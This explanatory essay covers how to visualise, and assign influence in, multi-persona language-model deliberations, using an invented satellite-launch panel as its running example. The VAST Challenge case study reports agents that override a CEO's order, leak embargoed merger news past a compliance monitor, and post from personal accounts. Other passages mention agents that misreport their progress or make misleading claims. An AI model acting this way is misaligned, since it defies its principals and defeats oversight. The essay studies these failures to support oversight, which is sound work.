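# Visualising the behaviour of multi-persona language-model systems

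## What a multi-persona system is, and what it means for one agent to influence a decision

A multi-persona language-model system is software in which language models write the words of several characters or roles, who discuss a question before the system produces one decision. A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, picking one, and repeating. If the passage opens with an instruction to answer as a tax lawyer or a hostile reviewer, the continuation usually takes on that manner. Designers use this to build debates, review panels and committees.

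*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a single model role-plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the panel's output for consistency. After a structured debate, the panel decides whether to ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. On hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the panel reached 79.9% accuracy at an average cost of $2,397 per case. The same model without the panel, OpenAI's o3, reached 78.6% at $7,850.

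Those figures measure the performance of the whole panel. Someone who has to defend a particular diagnosis needs to know which of the five doctors influenced it, and by how much. A display can help by using what the characters wrote to one another, or what the model computed while writing. Whether either source can answer the question depends on what "influenced" means.

### Personas, agents and the rule that decides

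A persona is a character, role or viewpoint that a language model adopts in part of its text, on instruction or unprompted. Even an ordinary chatbot has one. The undated working paper *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes it as the chatbot's overall character, including tone, values and preferences, and traces it to design choices ranging from the training data to the interface. A persona agent is a persona that takes its own turns in a conversation, usually through separate calls to a model, each of which sends the model text and gets text back. Elsewhere, "agent" often implies more. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent is a language model with memory, planning and tools, running in a loop of observation and action. A persona agent may have these features but doesn't need them.

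*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* also reserves "multi-persona" for systems that present several personas to the user at once, and "multi-agent" for systems whose agents divide a task. The distinction matters more to interface designers than to someone tracing a decision, because the personas or agents in either kind of system can argue before the system answers.

The transcript is the ordered record of everything the agents wrote, with the speaker of each turn. The overseer is the person who must understand, check or answer for the system's decision. The decision rule turns the agents' positions in the transcript into one output. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares voting, consensus, and a judge agent that selects the solution. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes variants of these rules. Consensus may require more than half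 of the agents, more than 66% of them, or all. In a vote, each agent may pick one answer, rank the answers, approve as many as it likes, or spread up to 25 points among them.

The decision rule limits how much any agent can affect the outcome. In a majority vote among three agents, a lone dissenter who changes sides turns a 2–1 result into 3–0 without changing the decision. If the rule requires unanimity, the same dissenter can block a decision. If a judge or summarising agent reads the discussion and writes the outcome, it need not count votes, and a minority argument can determine the outcome.

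### Three arrangements and the records they leave

The most common arrangement calls a model separately for each agent's turn. A controlling program keeps the transcript and, at each turn, builds a prompt from one agent's role instruction, the question and the earlier messages, sends it to a model, and appends the reply. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran a debate this way, with three agents speaking in a fixed order for four rounds, and took a majority vote over the last round. Only the first of the twelve messages was free of influence from the other agents. Some designs have every agent answer alone before the discussion starts, so the record also contains each agent's opening position.

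Calling the model separately for each agent leaves the clearest record. The program can log which agent it called, when, and with what prompt, so the speaker labels accurately show which agent's call produced each message. A full log can also show that two agents received different information, which the transcript alone may hide. Causes are still hard to trace. Qi and colleagues point out that one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through several rounds and set off failures that obscure the original error.

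In the second arrangement, one model writes the whole dialogue. The best-known early version is Solo Performance Prompting, described in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) and tested mainly on GPT-4. The prompt consists of a general instruction, two worked examples and the task. The model first lists the participants the task calls for, always including a leader named "AI Assistant". The participants then contribute what they know. The leader drafts a solution, collects criticism from each of the others, and revises until they are satisfied. For a story that had to mention the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album, GPT-4 created a "Jay Chou Fan" participant, who supplied the song's title.

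In stories that had to contain the answers to ten trivia questions, the method included 84.7% of the answers, compared with 77.0% for a plain prompt. On logic puzzles it scored 68.3%, compared with 57.7%. The less capable GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed no comparable benefit, and Llama 2 tended to stop after listing the participants. These are 2023 models, so the scores are of historical interest. A doubt that Wang and colleagues raised about their own method is more relevant today. They found it unclear how far assigning a persona adds knowledge in a given field, and a fitting persona could still give a wrong answer.

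Such a run produces one continuous stretch of text. The model writes the speakers' names along with everything else, and no change of call marks where one speaker stops. The personas also share a single context, so no persona can have information that the others lack. Because the Jay Chou Fan has no separate turn to skip, an overseer who wants to know how the story would have come out without that persona has to cut its lines and let the model continue from the cut, or forbid the persona in the prompt, which may also change the rest of the cast.

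Several voices can appear in a model's text even when nobody asks for personas. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning has no speaker labels, so a second model had to judge which words belonged to which voice, and the speakers it identified are estimates.

### What happens inside a model during one call

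Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

Attention is the mechanism by which the model, at one token, draws on information from earlier tokens. At token i, an attention component gives every token j up to and including i a weight a(i, j). The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The component then adds to the activation a weighted mix of vectors v(j) computed at those tokens:

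mix(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i

A layer contains many such components in parallel, each with its own weights, so the attention from one word to another has no single value. Any single number displayed for it is either one component's weight or an average of several.

After the last layer the model gives every token t in its vocabulary a score z(t), known as a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

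P(next token is t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so each output is a draw from a distribution. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats a model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, one for each prompt. To learn what the model would have written in reply to a different prompt, one has to run it enough times to estimate the distribution, or obtain the probabilities directly. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that even when the software always takes the most likely token, the outputs of hosted models still vary because of rounding and how the provider groups requests.

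In systems built from separate model calls, an agent's message reaches the next agent only as tokens in a prompt. Attention weights recorded during a judge's call can link its verdict to words in an earlier objection, but not to the computation that produced the objection. A decision may involve a dozen calls, and each measurement inside the model covers only one of them.

### Two kinds of display

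Interaction visualisation shows who said what to whom, when, and how positions changed. It uses the transcript and accompanying log, which record speakers, recipients, times, text and votes. For example, a timeline can mark the turn at which each agent changed sides. This works for any system that keeps a log, including one built on a commercial model whose internals the overseer cannot see.

Model visualisation displays quantities inside the model while it writes, such as attention weights or activations. A typical example colours the words of the prompt according to the attention they received when the model wrote its verdict. This requires access to the model's internal computation, but providers of commercial models commonly return only text and sometimes token probabilities.

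Both kinds of visualisation usually start from a run that has already happened. An arrow from one agent to another may show only that the first sent the second a message, and a bright colour on a word shows that the word had a large weight in a calculation. Neither measures what the decision would have been without that message or word.

### An invented example: the launch

Suppose a company has three persona agents discuss whether to approve a satellite launch. The agents are a budget officer, an engineer and a safety reviewer. All three run on the same model through separate calls, and each call contains the agent's role, the question and every earlier message. A summarising agent then reads the discussion and must begin its answer with either "approve" or "postpone". The system, the launch and the messages in the following transcript are invented.

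| Message | Agent | Content | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budget officer | Every week of delay brings a penalty under the customer's contract. | Approve |
| 2 | Engineer | The rocket has passed every test on the list. | Approve |
| 3 | Safety reviewer | No test on the list covered the backup valve below freezing, and the forecast is for frost. | Postpone |
| 4 | Budget officer | A second delay could lose the company the contract. | Approve |
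| 5 | Engineer | A valve of the same type worked in a cold test last year. | Approve |
| 6 | Budget officer | The launch window closes on Friday. | Approve |
| 7 | Safety reviewer | Last year's test answers the objection. | Approve |
| 8 | Summarising agent | All three agents support the launch. | Decision: approve |

The overseer here is the launch director, who signs the approval and wants to know which agent was behind it.

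### Five meanings of influence

The budget officer spoke most, with three of the seven messages before the decision. How much an agent says is easy to count and draw, but it is a poor guide to the agent's influence. Xu and colleagues gave some of their agents personality instructions. Agents told to be extraverted generally wrote longer justifications than those told to be introverted, but the side given either instruction won between 3.0 and 4.1 percentage points fewer of the disagreements. Telling agents to be less agreeable raised their success without systematically changing the length of their justifications.

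The safety reviewer spoke last, but the evidence is mixed on whether speaking last gives an agent more influence. Xu and colleagues had a stronger model debate two copies of a weaker one, and the stronger model's answer prevailed in 79.84% of the disagreements when it spoke first but only 58.83% when it spoke last. The same paper cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which agents wrote their views independently and the views placed later in the prompt had more influence. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that in political debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, whichever agent spoke first pulled the early rounds in its direction, but the difference had largely disappeared by the closing remarks. Speaking order may affect an agent's influence in a given design, but it cannot be used to measure that influence.

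Influence can also be defined by whose view won, as Xu and colleagues do. They count only questions on which the two sides gave different answers when asked alone and the group ended on one of the two, about 45% of the total. This measure is informative as a rate over hundreds of debates with the order deliberately switched. For a single decision, it shows only whether an agent's opinion matched the outcome. The budget officer and the engineer both wanted approval from the first message on, so both "won", and the measure cannot distinguish their influence. It also cannot rule out that the summarising agent would have approved with no discussion at all. Agents often keep their initial choice. Across the six settings in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), between 92.2% and 96.6% of final options were the same as the initial ones.

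The engineer appears to have changed another agent's answer, since the reviewer came to agree with it after message 5 and referred to its cold test. This is closer to what most people mean by influence, but the order of events doesn't show that the engineer caused the change. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent to answer again, in separate runs with and without the other agents' answers on view. Without them, 37% of the answers changed. With them, there were 2,436 changes, and in 1,342 of those cases the agent had also changed its answer in the run without peers, though not always to the same alternative. A display that drew an arrow for every change following a peer's message would have credited peers with many revisions that a bare request to reconsider also produced. When a peer does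 influence an answer, the effect can depend on what its message contains. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), the reasoning had a stronger effect than the bare answer.

Even a genuine change of mind may not affect the decision. If the summarising agent would have approved on a 2–1 split anyway, the engineer persuaded the reviewer without changing what the launch director signed.

That leaves changing the decision itself, which is the meaning an overseer needs. Influence in this sense is the change in the probability of a decision when somebody removes or alters an agent or its message and keeps all else the same. For a message m and a decision d:

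influence of m on d = P(d, conversation as it ran) − P(d, conversation with m removed or altered)

A positive value means that the message made the decision more likely. The definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Work on tracing agents' behaviour has been converging on this definition. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a family of methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event, run the system again from there and compare how well it does. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) swaps one agent's output for a valid reply that is as different as possible, then measures how far the final output moves. It contrasts this method with scores based on an agent's place in the network of connections, which do not depend on what the agent wrote.

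The definition still leaves choices open, so two analysts can apply it to the same transcript and get different numbers. One choice is what "all else" includes. If the director removes message 3, the objection about the valve, and keeps every other message as written, the summarising agent still reads the engineer's remark about a cold test and the reviewer's statement that it answers "the objection", and can infer most of what is missing. If the agents instead write messages 4 to 7 afresh, the valve may never come up. Keeping the later messages isolates the objection's direct effect on the summarising agent, while rewriting them also captures its effects on the other agents. Another choice is what replaces the removed message, since silence, a neutral remark and a firm endorsement of the launch each give a different comparison.

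Influence is harder to measure when agents cause a decision jointly. If either the budget officer's case or the engineer's would have been enough for approval, removing one of them changes nothing, so each gets an influence of zero even though together they led to the approval. Shah shows that testing one step at a time fails when steps interact in this way, which is why some contribution scores average over many combinations of agents.

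In message 7, the safety reviewer drops its objection to the launch. If the summarising agent would have postponed the launch had the objection remained, then on the counterfactual reading that message may have influenced the approval more than anything the budget officer wrote, even though the reviewer appears in the transcript to have lost the argument.

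## Displays of the conversation: timelines, graphs and layered summaries

Developers of multi-agent systems often read the record of a run as one long text file. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft who printed every message to the screen, saved the output and read it afterwards. In one run the researchers analysed, a team of five agents produced a log of 71 messages and 6,368 words before giving a wrong answer to a question about a baseball player's 1977 season.

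A display makes such a record quicker to search, but it also leaves things out. An overseer who doesn't know what is missing can mistake the display for the complete record.

### From log to picture

A program turns the log into a picture in up to six steps. It splits the log into events, labels the speaker and addressee of each, groups the events into episodes, summarises the episodes, links causes to effects, and draws the result. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this process in *AgentLens*, for a simulated town of 25 agents. They believed their system was the first for visually analysing the behaviour of such agents.

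In AgentLens, an event is one operation by one agent at one moment: perceiving or acting on its surroundings, storing or updating a memory, or calling the model to make a decision. In a debate, an event would usually be one message. But logs may also hold text that no other agent read. In the framework that Epperson and colleagues used, agents can log "thoughts" without sending them to anyone. If a display draws thoughts and messages the same way, a private doubt looks like an objection that the other agents ignored.

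With separate calls, it is clear who sent each message but less clear whom it addresses. In the launch example, the engineer's remark about a cold test (message 5) goes to everyone who speaks after it, although it answers only the safety reviewer. The display differs depending on whether the program records who received a message or whom it answered.

Long runs need larger units than single events. AgentLens first has a language model write a short description of what an agent was doing at each point in time. An embedding model then turns each description into a vector of 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program measures the similarity of two vectors x and y by the cosine of the angle between them:

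k(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For a stretch of n consecutive descriptions, the program computes a cost that simplifies to

cost = n × (1 − average similarity over all pairs in the stretch)

where the pairs include each description with itself. A uniform stretch costs nothing and a mixed one costs more. The program slides two neighbouring windows along the timeline and calculates, at each point, what a cut there would save:

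saving = cost(both windows together) − cost(left window) − cost(right window)

Suppose each window holds two identical descriptions, which have a similarity of 0 to those in the other window. Each window alone has a score of 0. Together they have an average similarity of 0.5 and a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so cutting between them lowers the total score by 2. If all four descriptions were identical, the cut would not lower the score. The program cuts where the reduction is largest.

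Lu and colleagues applied this to a writer agent's morning, which ran to 4,000 points in time. The program divided the morning into five segments, including one of sleeping and planning and one of dedicated writing. Run again on the writing segment alone, it produced five smaller ones, such as gathering ideas and brainstorming. They chose a method that is insensitive to short fluctuations, because a passing observation shouldn't break up hours of writing. In a deliberation, however, a brief event can matter. The safety reviewer changes sides in one sentence of message 7, and this kind of method could absorb that change into a longer segment about launch preparations.

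AgentLens names each segment after the description at its starting point, so users see later events in that segment only when they zoom in or open the details.

### What a line marked as a cause rests on

AgentLens draws orange lines from an operation to the earlier ones that may have caused it. If the log records that an agent retrieved a particular memory before it spoke, AgentLens can use that record to trace the earlier operation. If the log has no such entry, AgentLens compares the text of the operation with the text of every earlier one, and lists an earlier operation as a potential cause if their cosine similarity exceeds a set threshold.

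Text similarity is weak evidence of influence in a panel of personas. The agents discuss the same question and often run on the same model, so their messages resemble one another whether or not they influence one another. In the launch example, the engineer says the rocket "has passed every test on the list", and the reviewer replies that "no test on the list" covered the valve. The two messages share a phrase but take opposite sides. Later, the reviewer concedes immediately after the budget officer warns that the window closes on Friday. The deadline may have been the reason, but the two messages share few words, so a similarity threshold could easily miss the connection.

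Tracing works better when a piece of information has only one source. In a demonstration of AgentLens, the user gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party and then searched the other agents' memories for the word "party". The search showed that a second agent, Ayesha Khan, was telling a third about it. Khan's instructions did not mention a party, and the cause lines led back to an earlier conversation in which Rodriguez had invited her to help. A fourth agent, Sam Moore, had a memory of the party but had not talked to anyone about it. The display showed him in the same room as two agents discussing it, so the user inferred that he had overheard them.

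This is good evidence of how a fact passed between agents. It would also work for the valve problem if the valve were mentioned only in the safety reviewer's instructions. It can't show how the view that the company should launch spread, because any agent could have formed that view from the question alone.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, set a stricter standard for drawing a line, though for a different kind of record. AgentTrails deals with tool calls, in which an agent runs code, queries a database or opens a file. It turns the log into a provenance graph, a diagram of where each piece of data came from and where it went. The nodes are either actions or the data that the actions use and produce. The program draws a line from an earlier output e(j) to a later action a(i) when the later call mentions something that identifies the output:

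e(j) → a(i) if K(e(j)) ∩ refs(a(i)) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here K(e(j)) is the set of strings that identify the output, such as a filename or web address, and refs(a(i)) is the set of references in the later call's inputs. The condition j < i ensures that an action can depend only on earlier outputs.

Looser matches, such as a shared search term or column name, enter the graph only as candidates. A language model can then propose changes, and the program accepts those that respect the time order and refer to existing nodes. The user can tell the exact matches from the candidates and the model's edits. In a physics calculation, the graph showed that one intermediate constant was used in two energy calculations, which both fed into the final answer. The log had listed these steps as a plain sequence. It is not yet clear how often AgentTrails draws the right links. Wu and colleagues had labelled 234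 links by hand in ten runs and called the first results promising, but the full evaluation was still under way.

Persona agents rarely pass files to one another, but a designer could ask them to cite the number of each message they answer. The line from message 5 to message 7 would then come from the reviewer's own citation. That citation could be wrong, since a model can give a reason that had no effect on its answer, but an overseer could at least tell which lines agents had cited and which a program had inferred.

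### Timelines and position tables

The simplest picture of a deliberation is a timeline with one row per agent and one mark per message. It shows who spoke first, who fell silent, and what had already come up when an agent changed its mind. AgentLens uses a coloured curve for each agent instead of a straight row. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is the agent's location in the town. When agents interact, the program draws their curves closer together and fills the space between them. A text-only debate has no locations, so a designer could use the vertical axis for each agent's position on the question.

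The tool in *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) draws a single coding agent's work as a row of small rectangles and repeats the row four times, highlighting in turn the steps in which the agent searched, read, edited, and ran something, with the other steps in grey. For two attempts at the same software bug, the rows showed that the agent tested its edits repeatedly in one and not at all in the other. For a panel of personas, the rows could instead highlight objections, answers and concessions, but someone would have to check those labels against the transcript. Kawamoto and colleagues assign their labels with simple rules whose accuracy they had not yet measured.

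Their timeline also gives every step the same width, however long it took. This makes the timeline easier to read, but it hides pauses and can make a quick exchange look slow.

When an overseer cares mostly about who changed sides, a table of positions is clearer than a timeline. The table below covers the launch example. A new round starts whenever an agent who has spoken in the current round speaks again.

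| Agent | Round 1 (messages 1–3) | Round 2 (messages 4–5) | Round 3 (messages 6–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget officer | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Engineer | Approve | Approve | Silent (last position: approve) |
| Safety reviewer | Postpone | Silent (last position: postpone) | **Approve** |
| Approve–postpone, by last stated position | 2–1 | 2–1 | 3–0 |

The launch director can see at once that only one position changed, in the last round, and that this removed the only opposition, but the table doesn't explain the change. Three messages separate the reviewer's objection from its concession, and two of them came from the budget officer. A program that credited each change to the message just before it would attribute this one to the budget officer's remark about Friday, but the reviewer's own wording points to the engineer's cold test.

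Cells for rounds in which a persona did not speak also need care. If the table carried "postpone" forward into round 2 without a note, it would suggest that the reviewer had considered the engineer's answer and rejected it, when the reviewer had not yet been called again.

### Message graphs and well-connected agents

A message graph has a node for each agent and a line between each pair that communicated. The line is usually thicker if the pair exchanged more messages. The graph shows who had access to whom and whether some agents formed a separate group. Viewers are likely to assume that the agent with the most or thickest lines is the most important.

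In the launch example this would be a mistake. Suppose a program counts how many other agents later received each message. The budget officer's three messages reached other agents eight times, because the engineer received two of them and the safety reviewer and the summarising agent each received all three. The engineer's messages reached others six times and the reviewer's four. The budget officer therefore has the thickest lines and the reviewer the thinnest, even though the reviewer's concession may have settled the matter.

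If the program counts replies instead, the pattern reverses, though both graphs describe the same transcript accurately. The engineer answers the reviewer in message 5, and the reviewer answers the engineer in message 7. No other persona agent answers the budget officer, who ends up with no lines in the graph.

Some graphs of agent systems don't depict a conversation. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) uses three separate graphs. A component graph shows which parts of the system can use which others, a workflow graph sets the order in which they run, and a search graph records what happened in a run, including alternative paths. Zhang compares them to a computer program's variable declarations, its logic and its state while running. A line in the component graph means that one agent could have read another's output, so an overseer who mistakes this graph for a record of messages may infer exchanges that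 never occurred.

A picture of the intended process is still useful for comparison. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed *AgentCoord* alongside the work on AgentLens. It helps people draw such a picture before the agents start. The user enters a goal, and a language model drafts a plan in three stages: an outline of the tasks, the agents for each task, and the way those agents will work together. The user can try alternatives at every stage, run the plan and view the results beside the corresponding parts of the plan.

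Pan and colleagues wanted this structure because plain instructions leave too much open. Their example is an instruction for a chemist, a patent agent and a clinical researcher to draft a patent application "collaboratively". It doesn't specify who is mainly responsible for the draft or how to combine the three opinions. If a panel has to make decisions, not specifying how to combine opinions leaves it without a decision rule. An overseer who has the plan can check whether the agents followed it, for example whether the safety reviewer had the last word as planned.

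### Trees of branches

The displays so far show a single run. AGDebugger, built by Epperson and colleagues, lets a user edit an earlier message and rerun the conversation from there. The program saves the agents' state before it processes each message. When the user resets the conversation, it restores the saved state and opens a new session, leaving the original intact.

An overview chart shows each session as a column of small rectangles, one per message, with the newest at the bottom. The user can colour the rectangles by sender, recipient or type of message, and click on one to see its full text. After a reset, a new column appears beside the old one. A horizontal dash marks the point of the reset, and the messages above it are faint because both sessions share them. For tasks with a known answer, a tick or a cross shows whether the session succeeded.

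One column could show the launch director the original run, and another the run without the engineer's cold test. The columns line up, so the director could see where the conversations diverged as well as how they ended. This addresses the question of influence much more directly than a message graph does, because it shows what else could have happened. But each column is a single random draw, so a different ending may not be due to the missing message.

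The comparison also depends on how faithfully the program restores the agents. AGDebugger aims for a "good enough" state. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the page address and scroll position, but not everything running inside the page. Persona agents that only exchange text are easier to restore, if the program also saves any private notes or memories.

### Layered summaries

A user facing hundreds of messages will want to start with a summary and open the details only where something looks wrong. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organises a run into three layers borrowed from Activity Theory, a framework for describing human practices. In the paper's example, a community volunteer event is an activity, arranging the volunteers' tasks is an action within it, and sending an email is an operation.

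The top layer of DiLLS is a table of the plans the agents tried. For each plan, it lists the actions and their status (completed, failed or never started), which agents took part, and where they made progress or got stuck. A warning sign between two plans opens the system's explanation of why the earlier plan failed. Clicking on a stretch of progress opens the middle layer, which lists the operations in that action with a short result for each. The bottom layer contains the original log.

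DiLLS gets part of this information from the agents themselves, by prompting them to evaluate their work and report progress. A language model also summarises operations after the run. A mark for "progress" therefore records the system's assessment of its own work. Sheng and colleagues display these assessments so that developers can compare them with their own. If an agent wrongly reports success at the top layer, the developer has less reason to open the layer where the mistake is visible.

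DiLLS covers centralised systems, in which an orchestrator agent makes the plan and assigns the work. A debate among equals has no such plan to summarise, so a designer would need other layers. For the launch example, the layers might be the decision, the issues the agents discussed, and the messages. A language model could sum up the top layer as "The agents weighed the cost of delay against the test results and agreed to launch." That summary would be accurate but would omit the frost and the untested valve, which the example's own summarising agent also leaves out in message 8.

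A designer can reduce this danger with signals that don't depend on a generated summary. If the agents state their positions in a fixed format, a simple program can flag every change of side and every withdrawn objection. A flag would give the director a reason to open the discussion of the valve even if the summary above it read smoothly.

### Drawing the argument

Timelines and message graphs show that agents interacted, but not what they disagreed about. In *Conch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem for debate competitions between people. They observe that a plain line between two speakers can't show whether a response is an ordinary reply or a direct refutation.

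Conch divides a debate into blocks, which are brief arguments with their reasoning and evidence. A language model then identifies the clash points, or fundamental disagreements between the two sides, along with each side's viewpoint and the narrower disagreements that follow from the clash points. It assigns these to the blocks where they come up and links blocks that are logically related, so that each disagreement has a path of connected blocks from its first appearance to its last.

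The display arranges the debate along circular timelines that form a spiral. This saves space in a debate that can have 181 turns, and it lets a reader follow one disagreement through several sessions. A separate bar chart shows the debaters' refutation strategies, and the full text appears alongside for checking.

For the launch, this approach would produce a short path for the disagreement about the valve: the reviewer's objection in message 3, the engineer's answer in message 5 and the reviewer's acceptance in message 7. The budget officer's three messages would form another path, about the cost of delay, which nobody disputes. The director could see that the objection received only one answer, about a valve "of the same type", and that nobody asked whether that valve was similar enough to the backup valve on this rocket. A message graph would not show that this question was missing.

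The quality of such a picture depends on its labels. Three debate experts checked Conch's labels and accepted, on average, 93.2% of those for the division into blocks, 95.2% of those for strategies and 92.7% of those for the placement of clash points and disagreements. These figures measure precision, so they do not count arguments that the program missed, but the experts also judged that the argument paths had essentially no omissions.

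Those results come from formal debates with declared sides and long speeches, whereas agents on a panel may change sides halfway through or agree from the start. Conch also treats blocks of fewer than 20 words as too short to contain a clash point. That is reasonable for a speech, but every message in the launch example is shorter than that, including the reviewer's six-word concession. A designer adapting the method for persona agents would have to change that rule.

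### A test case: the leaked merger

The 2026 VAST Challenge, a visual analytics competition, asked entrants to investigate a group of agents that had broken an embargo. In the scenario, TenantThread, a company that sells software to landlords, has secretly agreed to merge with the property owner CivicLoom Realty Partners. Nobody may reveal the merger before 6 p.m. on 5 June 2046, and an automated compliance tool called the Judge is supposed to prevent leaks. At about 5 p.m. the news appears on FleX, a social network. A local newspaper, the SaltWind Journal, has also spent weeks exposing how TenantThread scores tenants. The entrants work for CivicLoom's lawyers, who want to know whether TenantThread's team leaked the merger deliberately or whether the system broke down under pressure.

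The organisers broke this down into three questions. What events, causal relationships and decisions led to the release, and what allowed the post to get past the embargo enforcement? How did this behaviour compare with what the agents, systems and people involved normally did? Were there earlier signs that a release was possible, and if so, why did they lead to no noticeable action?

Hua, Coscia and Endert (2026) describe the data and their own entry in *Targeted and Traceable Investigation of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogue*. The log has 23 rounds: 13 daily ones between 17 May and 4 June, and 10 hourly ones on 5 June. Besides the Judge, the participants are Social-Manager-Agent, Platform-Trust-Agent, Legal-Agent, PR-Agent and PR-Intern-Agent. A timeline that gave every round the same width would use more than two-fifths of its length for the last day and hide the fact that the 13 daily rounds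 are spread over 19 calendar days.

Hua and colleagues used a system called AgentK to draw a knowledge graph instead. A knowledge graph stores statements as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Legal-Agent – overrides – CEO's order". Its nodes can be people, companies, posts or orders as well as agents, so users can query it about anything the conversation mentions.

They first split the log into 23 text documents, one per round. Each document began with the title, date, background and list of participants, followed by the transcript with every speaker named. The names helped the language model work out who "she" or "they" referred to when it extracted the triples. AgentK then merged triples with the same meaning and attached the date, source and other details of each document to the nodes and lines that came from it.

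To find a starting point, the team looked for densely connected areas of the graph and searched for names they knew from the background, such as SaltWind. They then selected the region around an agent and collapsed it into a single "super node". A language model labelled this node and wrote a summary of the region, guided by the competition's question. Users can click on a sentence in the summary to see the triples behind it, and from there reach the original text.

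Social-Manager-Agent stood out in the graph because it had many connections. On 23 May it had written on its personal account that "next week is going to be even more interesting", and nobody reacted. On 29 May it posted again and tagged the chief executives of both companies, without revealing any terms of the deal. Hua and colleagues treat both posts as early warnings.

Their account of 5 June begins with the SaltWind Journal publishing the merger at around 5 p.m. Legal-Agent then overrode the CEO's order to stay silent, arguing that the embargo no longer mattered once a third party had published the news. It told PR-Intern-Agent to issue the official press release, but this had not happened by 6 p.m. Legal-Agent and Social-Manager-Agent instead confirmed the merger from their personal accounts. Platform-Trust-Agent refused to post despite repeated urging.

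The summaries in AgentK are easier to check than most because a reader can trace each sentence back to the transcript. This helps the reader catch invented statements, but it is less useful for finding omissions, since a message that the language model never turned into a triple does not appear in the graph.

Starting from the best-connected agent also affects what the investigator finds. The number of lines around an agent depends on how many statements the model extracted about it, and an agent whose job is to post in public is likely to have many. Legal-Agent's decision to override the CEO looks at least as important to the outcome as anything Social-Manager-Agent wrote in May. The team found that decision anyway, but an overseer in a hurry might have stopped at the agent with the most lines.

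The early warnings are persuasive mainly in hindsight. Hua and colleagues don't compare the post of 23 May with Social-Manager-Agent's other posts, so readers can't tell whether it was unusual. The organisers' question about normal behaviour was meant to provide that comparison. If the agent teased its followers every week, the post would be weak evidence of a warning.

The order of events on the last afternoon matters more. According to the organisers, the embargoed news appeared on FleX through accounts linked to TenantThread's automated communications. Hua and colleagues say the newspaper had it first and the agents then confirmed it. Both accounts can be true if the organisers were describing only what happened on FleX. But if the newspaper was first, the agents' posts were not the original leak, and how the newspaper got the story still needs explaining. The knowledge graph takes its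 dates from whole documents, so it can put the rounds in order but is poorly suited to settling this question on its own. To order two events within the same hour, an investigator has to go back to the transcript.

Hua and colleagues leave open whether this was a deliberate leak or a breakdown, and they report no comparison with an official solution. Their reconstruction gives CivicLoom's lawyers a list of decisions to examine, with Legal-Agent's override near the top. It is unclear whether Social-Manager-Agent would have confirmed the merger without that override, because the log contains only the run in which Legal-Agent gave the order. Social-Manager-Agent had been hinting at the deal since May, and Platform-Trust-Agent held out under pressure on the same afternoon.

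## Naming the responsible agent from the transcript

CivicLoom's lawyers want to know who was responsible for the leak, and most people who open the log of a failed run have the same kind of question. Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from that log, the agent at fault and the step at which it went wrong. A step is one action by one agent, so in a debate it is one message. Developers attribute failures by hand when they debug a system. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a language model can do it by reading the log.

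### Two definitions of the step at fault

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, so a definition has to settle which one counts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

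responsible step = smallest i such that correcting step i turns the failure into a success

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point at which failure became inevitable:

responsible step = smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails

The definitions give different answers when one agent makes a mistake that another was supposed to catch. Suppose the launch in the invented example goes ahead, the backup valve freezes and the rocket is lost. Suppose the engineer's message 5 was misleading, because the valve in last year's cold test had a heater. Suppose also that the summarising agent always follows a unanimous panel, and postpones the launch if a safety objection is unresolved.

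Under the first definition, the engineer is responsible. Message 5 is the earliest mistake, and if the engineer had mentioned the heater, the safety reviewer would have kept its objection and the launch would not have gone ahead. Under the second, the safety reviewer is responsible. The panel could still have stopped the launch after message 5, because the reviewer's job was to check such claims, but it lost that chance when the reviewer accepted the claim in message 7.

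Each answer suits a different repair. A developer who wants the engineer to describe tests accurately would change the engineer's instructions, while one who wants a panel that can cope with a misleading statement would change the reviewer's. If a display prints "responsible agent: engineer" without the definition of responsibility it used, the launch director can't see that there was a choice.

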